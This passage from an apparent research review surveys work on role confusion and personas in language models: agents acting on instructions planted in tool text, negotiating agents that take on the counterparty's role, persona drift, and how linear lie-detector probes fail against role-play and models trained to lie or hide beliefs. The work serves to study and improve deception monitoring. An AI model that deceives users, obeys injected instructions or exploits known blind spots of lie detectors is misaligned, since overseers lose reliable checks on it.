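Some of this mark comes from formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to the model's earlier messages. When the model had to answer immediately, removing that block reduced the rate of "you" for its own messages from 79% to 10%.

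A difference in the texts probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree, even though both included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Li and colleagues found that both models could recognise their own messages, but they used neutral texts that didn't resemble any particular role. Probably the tag leaves a mark that the model can use when style gives no hint, and style can outweigh it when the two conflict. Repeating the edits on messages written in the style of a different role could test this.

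The mark shows who wrote the text, so it also differs from the slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found, which hold what the text says about somebody.

Training must account for some of the variation between models, because Qwen3.8-27B has the mark but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture, do not. Li and colleagues suspect that the mark develops when a model trains as an agent and has to keep its own actions apart from everything else in the conversation.

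### Role probes as detectors

If role confusion makes a model follow instructions from the wrong source, role probes might detect the confusion before the model acts on it. Gupta and Tembey tested this in October 2026 (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*) on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. For each model, they used 2,000 texts that contained instructions the user had not given and 1,000 harmless texts.

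They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random text with such instructions above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Texts compared with the harmless ones | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| All texts with unwanted instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Those the model obeyed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Those it did not obey | 0.631 | 0.757 |

The probe did better on the texts the model went on to obey, as one would expect if role confusion contributes to obedience. But those texts may have differed in wording or length, so the result does not prove that it does.

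A method that measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on the texts the models obeyed, scoring 0.949 for Qwen and 0.887 for Gemma. Gupta and Tembey adapted the role probe to measure how much a text resembled system text, while the original study measured resemblance to user text or reasoning. The adapted probe's scores are therefore a good reason not to rely on that version alone, but they don't test the original.

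### Agents that take on each other's roles

Role confusion can also show in how a model behaves. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) found that when a customer's AI agent negotiates a hotel booking with the hotel's agent, one agent sometimes abandons its role and mirrors the other. In one example, the customer's agent started to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

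The study covered more than 2,500 conversations in 66 configurations of customer and seller agents. Most were about hotel rooms, cars or supply contracts. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had echoed, and its judgments matched human judgments 91.1% of the time in a sample of 150 conversations.

Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the kind of sale. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, while GPT-5 echoed in 2 to 10% of conversations. Size doesn't explain the differences, because Llama 3.1 had low rates at both 8 billion parameters (11.5%) and 70 billion (9.1%).

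Reasoning made little difference. Models that reasoned first echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Telling the customer's agent that it represented only the customer's interests reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two thirds of conversations.

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, so a short test could easily miss it. Echoing fell the most, to 9%, when Shekkizhar and colleagues required every reply to have one field for the agent's role and another for its message. They couldn't test the Gemini models this way, and those included the models that echoed most, so the 9% isn't directly comparable with the overall rates. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

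### Merge or imitation?

An agent that talks like hotel staff may have merged the two roles internally, or it may represent both correctly and continue in the style of the text it has just read. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked only at what the agents wrote, not at their activations.

It seems unlikely that models fully merge themselves with the other speaker. Requiring agents to describe their own role in each structured reply greatly reduced echoing, which suggests that they still had the information about their role but hadn't been using it enough. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that, in shorter conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's emotions along separate directions.

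Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents did, which suggests that habits from training play a part. Developers train chat models to serve customers, so the seller's role is close to a model's default behaviour. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on simulated conversations between models, proposes that a model in the client's role tends to revert to acting like an assistant. The medical consultations in the echoing study fit this explanation less well, because most models never echoed there, even though a patient is no more like an assistant than a customer is.

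*SPASM* also suggests the software as a possible cause. If two agents share one transcript with fixed role labels, one of them receives its partner's messages labelled as its own, so the mix-up is already in the input. This probably did not happen in the echoing study, because each agent had its own version of the conversation.

In a pilot analysis of conversations between several agents, *ATC* (2026) found that agents that strayed further from their own role tended to take on more of another agent's role (a correlation of 0.76). That rules out random drift as the main explanation, but the pattern could arise either because the model merges the two agents or because it imitates one while still telling them apart. To find out which, researchers could take an open model that has begun to echo the other agent, use probes to check whether it still distinguishes the customer from the seller, and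 patch that information to see whether the behaviour changes.

### The Assistant as a direction

A persona is a character that a model speaks as. The default persona is the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chat model to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the Assistant from other personas in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They computed it as follows:

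1. They had the model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as a gamer, an oracle or a ghost, with five different prompts for each character.
2. Another model checked the answers, and the researchers kept those that were in character.
3. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one vector per character.
4. They did the same for answers the model gave as the default Assistant, and subtracted the average of the character vectors:

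*v* = mean(Assistant) − mean(characters)

The direction *v* is the Assistant Axis. The further an activation lies along it, the more the model is in its usual Assistant mode. The characters differed most from one another along a similar direction, with bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering also worked in models that had not yet had any assistant training. Moving them towards the Assistant end produced more text from the viewpoint of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. So the Assistant seems to draw partly on human characters that the model had already learned.

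Lu and colleagues then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In some of these conversations, a drifting model confirmed a user's delusions or encouraged a distressed user to withdraw from other people.

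The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, so "drift" was not simply a slow buildup. A practical question could bring the model back.

Models further from the Assistant end were more likely to answer harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the distance doesn't show which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

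The researchers could limit drift by setting a minimum for each activation's position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, with *v* scaled to length one, and τ is the minimum. The last term is zero when the position is above τ, and otherwise it raises the position to τ. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful character, without lowering scores on tests of ability. None of the three models was a reasoning model or among the most capable of its time, so it isn't clear how well the results carry over to current models.

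### What a character keeps of the Assistant

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the Assistant is still present when a model plays a character, or whether the character replaces it. The study uses sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B-IT in three situations: answering as the Assistant, playing one of four characters (a janitor named Jamy, an English teacher named Jane, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), and writing a story about somebody.

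They looked for features at the boundary between turns and at the words "you" and "I", in an early, a middle and a late layer. They then steered the model with each feature to see what that feature does, and checked their main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

In the three layers, the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the Assistant, while stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. One of the features shared with role-play makes the model validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four characters. A feature for being an artificial system was active for every character, including the dog, in between 47% and nearly 99% of samples.

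The characters therefore seem to be the Assistant with something added. They had the most in common in the early layer. Features for a character's tone of voice mostly appeared in the middle layer, and many features for its subject matter, such as teaching or heavy machinery, appeared only in the late layer.

Part of the contrast with stories may come from the format. A janitor in a role-play talks to the user, so a feature for comforting the user is relevant there, while a janitor in a story talks to other characters. Danilov and colleagues left out features tied to the user's "you" when they compared the situations, but they also used different characters for the stories. A better comparison would use the same janitor in the role-play and the story.

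They also found two features that were almost always active in role-play and requested stories but rarely in ordinary Assistant replies. Suppressing them made the model sound like the Assistant describing a character instead of speaking as the character. The researchers call the associated state Immersive Simulation Mode, and it sometimes appeared when nobody had asked for a role-play. One of the two features was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users expressing stress and about 16% of replies to those expressing anger. Gemma entered this state immediately and Llama over several turns, which may be part of the drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

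If a character is built on top of the Assistant, the Assistant's habits can show up in the character, as when the dog offers emotional support. This can be called persona bleed, though the term is not standard. It is milder than a merge because the characters still have features of their own. It also raises the question of whose beliefs a lie detector would pick up during a role-play.

The Assistant may even affect how a character judges its own writing. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles as 22 different personas, then say, as each persona in turn, whether it had written each summary. Every persona claimed its own summaries at least as often as any other persona claimed them, but many also claimed the work of others. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with 97% probability, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with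 only 30% probability.

For personas very unlike the Assistant, the best predictor was

Δ*H* = *H*_Assistant − *H*_persona

where *H* is the model's average uncertainty about the next word as it reads the summary in that persona. A persona tended to claim text that was easier to predict in its own voice than in the Assistant's. Comparing it with the persona that had actually written the summary worked less well. G. suggests that the model uses the Assistant as a standard alternative whenever it has to decide whether a character wrote something. The evidence consists of correlations in one model, so this is still a hypothesis.

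### Characters that fade or become alike

Models also drift out of assigned characters, usually back towards the Assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. Over time, the models portrayed the characters' knowledge, style and personality less accurately and responded more as they would without a persona. This happened faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they interviewed the character.

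*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier research that found significant drift within as few as eight rounds. A common explanation is that the prompt that assigns the character gets less attention as the conversation grows. That alone doesn't explain why models lose an assigned character faster when they get practical requests, unless those conversations also contained more text. Together with the drift that Lu and colleagues found, the results suggest that practical tasks move a model towards the Assistant, whichever persona it started with, and that emotional or philosophical conversations move it away.

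Different characters can also give the same answers. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 detailed profiles, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire and judged 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. To measure how many of the five options a group of personas really uses, the researchers calculated

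*E* = 1 / Σ *p*_c²

where *p*_c is the share of personas that choose option *c*. *E* is 1 if they all choose the same option and 5 if they use all five equally.

Human participants averaged 3.69 on the personality questions. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model with extra training for role-play, averaged 1.36 and chose the middle option 83.7% of the time. On the moral scenarios, it had the widest range of all the models, at 4.27. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, with 2.98 on personality and 1.20 on morality. On 17 of the moral scenarios, all 1,144 of its personas gave the same answer. Political views explained at most 0.5% of the variation in moral judgements in any model.

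This probably happened because the model failed to use most of the profile, and which parts it ignored depended on the task. It is less likely that the model merged a thousand people into one, since it answered as one persona at a time and didn't have to keep them apart in a single text. Models that followed the assigned personality traits most closely had the opposite fault. They exaggerated the traits, so their "high" and "low" groups differed far more than groups of real people do. The study measured only answers, so the activations may still have contained details that had no effect on the answers.

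### One Assistant in 31 languages

Qwen3-32B represents the Assistant differently across languages, although a single persona should look much the same in all of them. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages and compared each with the English axis using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap between the two languages.

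Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. In these languages, the model's default state was also further from the Assistant end of the English axis. Chinese was an exception. Its axis had a similarity of only 0.621 to the English one, although Chinese is one of the most common languages online. Yet its default state was closer to the Assistant end of the English axis than that of any other non-English language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks.

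This is a little like a split, because the model represents one persona differently depending on the language. The representations still overlap considerably, and steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering along the English axis. The difference matters more for the minimum that Lu and colleagues set to limit drift, because a minimum based on English would alter the model's normal state in all 30 other languages, though not in English. The prompts were machine translations that no human had checked, which may have added to the differences.

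### Whose instructions, and whose interests?

People who oversee AI agents usually have a log of the conversation with role tags. The tags show which source the software assigned to each piece of text, but not which source the model treated it as coming from. If an agent acts on a sentence in a web page, a reviewer who sees the "tool" tag may wonder why the agent disobeyed its user, when the model may have taken the sentence for the user's own request.

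Role probes could add the missing information, but so far they make too many mistakes to settle individual cases, and they require access to the model's activations. Li and colleagues' questions about authorship require only the model's answers, so outside auditors could also use them on closed models. For payments and other actions that are hard to undo, it would be safer for the software to get the user's confirmation through a separate channel than to rely on the model to identify who is speaking.

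An agent can also know who is speaking and still serve the wrong side. Alice's booking agent should represent the interests of Alice, its principal, when it deals with the hotel, its counterparty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that most tests of agents involve only two parties and reward the agent for helping whoever it is talking to. In a negotiation, the same scoring would reward Alice's agent for helping the hotel.

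Checking whether the agent finished the job doesn't help much to detect echoing either. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended successfully, so every case they counted would have passed that check. A better test would compare the deal with what Alice asked for, including her budget and anything she wanted to keep private.

*ATC* proposes checking each message against the agent's role before other agents receive it, and having the agent rewrite any message that doesn't fit. This could stop an error from spreading, since other agents may treat a message as valid once it is in the shared conversation. But an agent can sound like a customer throughout and still accept a bad price, so the deal needs a separate check.

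## Do lie detectors read the model's belief or its character's?

Lying means asserting something you believe is false. An honest mistake isn't a lie, so a lie detector has to detect what a model believes, not just whether its answer is wrong. In role-play, whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the model's belief or the character's counts. For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist may write that NASA faked the Moon landing. The character believes this, but the same model answering as the Assistant would say the landing was real.

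von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, go by the Assistant's belief. They define a model's default belief as what it consistently asserts as the Assistant when it has no incentive to lie. To measure it, they asked each question five times with a prompt that said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and dropped questions that the model got wrong. Any later answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it suits the character. Their reason is practical, since a false answer misinforms the user whether the model was lying or acting.

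*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a different view, from work by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah on how models select personas. On this view, a model that knows how to make a poison could deceive the user by answering as a character who doesn't know, even though "no persona is ever lying".

The default-belief definition is easier to test, because researchers can measure the model's belief before the role-play starts. But it counts statements made in character as lies when they contradict that belief. If a user asks the model to play a flat-earther, its claim that the Earth is flat doesn't deceive the user, yet a detector that works perfectly by this definition would flag the claim as a lie.

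The default belief can also depend on the name in the prompt. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained the model on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain false claim. Afterwards, the model acted as though it believed the claim only when the prompt called it Qwen3.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Most lie detectors for language models are linear probes. To test whether these probes track the model's belief or its character's, von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 characters who disagree with the facts. Five are present-day people, such as an astrologer, five are fictional, including a Harry Potter wizard and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character but never told the model how to answer.

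Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the Assistant and once as a character. Each of the 8,916 responses was a short sentence. Llama judged whether each pair of answers clearly disagreed, and the first author then checked the questions and answers by hand.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, plus a version of one that they had adapted to conversations. On Llama, six of the nine probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. AUROC here measures how well a probe ranks true answers above false ones.

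These scores are less impressive than they look because every true answer came after the Assistant's prompt and every false one after a character's prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting that the model was in character. To rule this out, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt. For example, they paired the conspiracy theorist's prompt once with the claim that the moon landing was fake and once with the Assistant's statement that it was real.

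Several probes did much worse on this shared-persona test. One, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Guessing would score 0.5, so the probe tended to rate the true answers as more like lies than the false ones. The drop was not simply due to inserting text that the model would not have written there, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the Assistant's prompt instead.

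### Three things a probe can mistake for truth

A low score on the shared-persona test could mean that a probe follows the character's belief. But the true answer is also unexpected in that context, and it disobeys the prompt. In ordinary training data, true answers tend to be the expected and obedient ones, so a probe may have learned to detect those properties instead of truth. Researchers call such a misleading property a confounder. von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of three:

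- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz that awards points only for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, it is far more likely to say that 11 is not a prime number than that it is.
- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts Nora.
- Compliance: the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the false answer, "[11]", has the right ones.

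The table shows the results for Llama. The last row is a new probe that the researchers designed to avoid these confounders.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
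| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
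| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance results are the most striking because nobody in that test has a false belief. Eight of the nine earlier probes still did worse than guessing, and seven scored below 0.2. They rated a wrong sum in the correct brackets as more honest than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. But four of them scored at least 0.99 on the persona-belief test, so they were not rating statements as true because Nora would agree with them.

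The scores also varied a lot between models. The probe in the third row fell to 0.201 on the shared-persona test with Gemma 3. Only one earlier probe, the one trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt, stayed above 0.9 on that test in all three models. Its training data included honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so the probe could not learn to classify a reply by its prompt.

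The "Did you lie?" probe's results are the hardest to explain. On Gemma 4 it was almost perfect on all three confounder tests, yet it scored 0.171 on the shared-persona test. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't found. The model may also be answering the follow-up question in character. A conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was faked has lied if he has just called it real. If the model does this, the probe follows the character's belief, but nobody has tested this.

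### A probe trained on forced wrong answers

The researchers trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, some of them negated. They added questions where following the prompt means giving the wrong answer. In one example, the model is instructed to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data included both "Yes" and "No" replies and labelled "Yes" as honest. Because the honest reply is disobedient and unlikely, the probe can't use obedience or likelihood as a stand-in for truth.

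The new probe's average score across characters was at least 0.900 in all three models, with either separate prompts or a shared one. Its near-perfect scores on the confounder tests are less surprising, because its designers chose the training data with those confounders in mind.

Much of the improvement on Llama came from changing where the probe reads. The original probe for true and false statements reads the last word of a statement and scored 0.607 on Llama's shared-persona test. Reading the marker at the end of the model's turn instead raised the score to 0.898, and adding both the forced answers and a chat format raised it to 0.975. The forced answers seem to matter much more on Gemma 4. The earlier probe trained on chat replies also reads the end of the turn, but it scored 0.215 there, while the new probe scored 0.988.

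The new probe did worst on fictional characters. With Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for the Harry Potter wizard on the shared-persona test. One question put to the wizard was whether a winged horse is a living animal, which is true in the books and false outside them. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

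Each of these conversations had only one question, and a prompt assigned the character. The study did not test characters that emerge gradually, as in the long conversations where Lu and colleagues saw models drift away from the Assistant.

### Why a score near zero can be good news

A truth probe can score far below 0.5 on a model trained to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a simpler explanation for this than the model hiding the truth or no longer representing it.

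In Jayabahu's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and give a rival the opposite. Suppose we train a probe only on conversations with allies. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same there, so nothing in the training data determines which of them the probe learns to read. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that

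AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that reads the required answer will therefore score near zero as a truth probe, even if the truth is still in the activations.

Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B after training it with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on allies scored 0.006 at the last layer, while one trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth.

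The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second probe had about twice as many examples. It also needed labelled lies, which the developers of a real monitor may not have. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt. To check this, Jayabahu made a version where the model has to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, a probe trained on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, though this model lied less consistently.

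A probe can read the bit even if the model doesn't use it. When Jayabahu steered the reward-trained Gemma along the direction the better probe found, the model gave at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000.

The training prompt can also determine what a probe reads. Jayabahu tested two probes on Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt. One probe had been trained on that prompt and the other on a different one. Both scored perfectly on new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. Testing the probes only on honest text would not have revealed this difference.

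### Does the model come to believe its character?

If role-play changed what a model represents as true, a lie detector that followed the character's beliefs would be reading the model correctly. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether role-play has this effect, using 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. It compared false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

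A truth probe scored each claim on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert the claim, then told it that many experts disagree and checked whether it stood by the claim. Finally, they tested whether the model used the claim to answer related questions.

They compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, here bad medical advice, behaves badly much more widely. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

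| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the shift covers only false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while the percentages cover 13 kinds of false statement.

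Training the model on in-character answers made it introduce itself as the character 98% of the time, but hardly changed the truth scores for the character's false beliefs. When challenged, the model often gave up a false claim while staying in character. Prompting alone also left the truth scores mostly unchanged. However, false claims the character would have believed consistently scored higher than those it would have rejected.

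In intensive character training, the model learned from a written description of the character's outlook and from the character's reflections on itself. It then defended the character's claims about as often as the misaligned model defended its own, though the truth scores moved less than half as far. So the answer depends on how the model came to play the character. A model prompted to play Darwin mostly keeps its own beliefs, while one given intensive character training has begun to adopt some of Darwin's.

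These truth scores may be unreliable because Sturgeon and colleagues built their probe from the same kind of plain true and false statements as the weakest truth probe in von Klinski and colleagues' tests. When they checked it on ordinary facts in chat format, it scored 0.92 at the layer they used but did no better than guessing at some earlier layers. The tests of what the model defends and reasons from don't depend on the probe, and they also suggest that ordinary role-play is shallow.

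von Klinski and colleagues make another criticism, that the false claims were in the user's message, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results when they put the claims in the model's own turn.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

Characters can also be used to build a lie detector. Al Zami and colleagues had models play 12 deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and an expert who feigns ignorance, and 13 honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a novice who admits to not knowing. They averaged the activations for each character, keeping only answers that another model judged to be fully in role, and calculated

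*d* = mean(deceptive characters) − mean(honest characters)

This persona direction is built much like the Assistant Axis. In theory, the further an answer's activations lie along it, the more likely the answer is a lie.

They tested it on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers by four models. The benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when it isn't pressured to lie, which is essentially its default belief. In the hardest part, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though earlier tests showed that it knows. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on these denials for Llama 3.3 70B.

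The persona direction scored 0.912 on the same part, but it was detecting denials of knowledge rather than lies. Of Llama's 139 lies there, 125 were denials of knowledge, while in most of its honest answers it said that it did know. Checking only whether an answer denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. A version of the direction built only from characters who deny or admit knowledge flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

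The decisive test therefore uses only replies that read, in full, "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies, meaning the model did know the answer, and 112 were honest. Because the wording is identical, a detector can't use it to tell the lies from the honest replies.

For this, Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places. They put the same denials after every question and calculated

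*k* = mean(answerable questions) − mean(unanswerable questions)

This knowledge direction involves no characters and no lies that a model produced itself. The researchers compared each direction with 1,000 random directions to see whether it was better than chance. The last column shows the score that only the top 2.5% of the random directions exceeded.

| Model | Persona direction, all lies | Persona direction, same words | Knowledge direction, same words | Random directions, same words |
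|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.441 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The first column averages each model's scores across its parts of the benchmark. The persona direction did well there on every model except Qwen. When the words were the same, it did no better than the best random directions on Llama and Qwen, and only slightly better on Mistral and Gemma. The knowledge direction did clearly better than the best random directions on Llama and Mistral, and slightly better on Qwen. It did no better on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

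The lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so even the good results may come from the knowledge direction detecting something about the questions rather than whether the model knows the answers. An ordinary probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions did about as well on Llama's identical replies, scoring 0.779.

The persona direction may not be specific to deception either. The researchers built a similar direction from flattering and blunt characters, none of them deceptive. Without the part about hazardous knowledge, this direction ranked Llama's lies slightly better than the one built from deceptive characters (0.936 against 0.917).

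A good ranking also doesn't guarantee that a detector catches many lies. Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of the honest answers. At that cutoff, the best of the six detectors they compared caught 47% of the lies on Llama, 43% on Gemma, 23% on Mistral and 3% on Qwen. If 10 of 1,000 answers were lies, the best detector on Llama would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 10 honest answers.

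### Trained liars that may not be lying

Researchers also test detectors on models they have trained to lie, known as model organisms. One such model has learned to treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. It is lying only if it believes the user is a woman, and it might instead have learned to produce certain phrases without holding that belief.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of open models trained to lie or hide something, and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. For example, an earlier model trained to believe that its user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time in new situations. Detectors may fail on such models because the models aren't lying.

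Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that reason in writing before they answer. Each states its hidden belief in its reasoning and denies it in its reply. Because the models could have learned to write this reasoning without holding the belief, the researchers also tested some of them on tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. In one, the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about their trip to the bakery, and the wording depends on whether the user is a man or a woman. Among models trained on a belief about gender, those based on Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of such cases and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%.

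The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on models trained to lie. A detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A separate model that read the liars' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the belief.

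Training is not the only cause of these failures. The first two detectors still did little better than guessing when a prompt, instead of training, made a model hide the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test, so training probably caused its drop in score.

Cooney and colleagues also included role-play among their prompted lies. They warn that a model might sincerely adopt a character's false belief, in which case it would not be lying by their definition. Results from Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that models rarely adopt a character's beliefs in this way when only a prompt assigns the character.

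### How much of the failure is about whose belief is read?

The detectors' failures seem to come mostly from ordinary spurious correlations. Probes fail even on the bracket test, where no character has a false belief, and persona directions respond to the wording of a denial. The strongest evidence is that the new probe, which was trained on simple facts without any characters, could still separate true answers from false ones after a flat-earther's prompt. If the flat-earther's beliefs had replaced the Assistant's in the activations, better training data should not have helped.

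Confusion over whose belief a detector reads probably explains a smaller part. It is the most natural explanation for the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4, and it may contribute to the trouble with fictional worlds. It could matter more for models with intensive character training, because their truth scores start to move towards the character's beliefs.

No study has measured how much a lie detector's output depends on the character's belief. The shared-persona test can't show this, because its true answer is unlikely, goes against the instructions and contradicts the character's belief. A better test would ask the conspiracy theorist to read out NASA's account of the Moon landing. The true statement would then be likely and follow the instructions, and it would contradict only the character's belief. A probe that still rated it as a lie would probably be detecting that belief.

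## Which methods can find a merged or misattributed individual?

A lie detector gives one score to a whole statement. If a model writes that Dr Patel the dentist lost her licence, the score might show that something is wrong, but not whether the model has confused her with another Dr Patel. To find that out, we need a method that reads the people, their attributes and the links between them.

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed propositional probes, which do this for short texts by turning a model's activations into a list of simple facts. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the list should be WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

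### From activations to a list of facts

The method has four steps:

1. A name probe reads the activation at each token and returns one of a fixed set of names, or nothing.
2. Other probes do the same for countries, occupations and foods.
3. For each attribute it finds, the method compares the activation there with the activation at every name. It uses only the binding subspace, the small set of directions that hold the binding IDs.
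4. It pairs the attribute with the name that matches best.

Probes that read names and attributes separately need much less training. With 50 names and 50 countries, there are 2,500 possible facts about who lives where, but the probes need only 100 directions to recognise the words.

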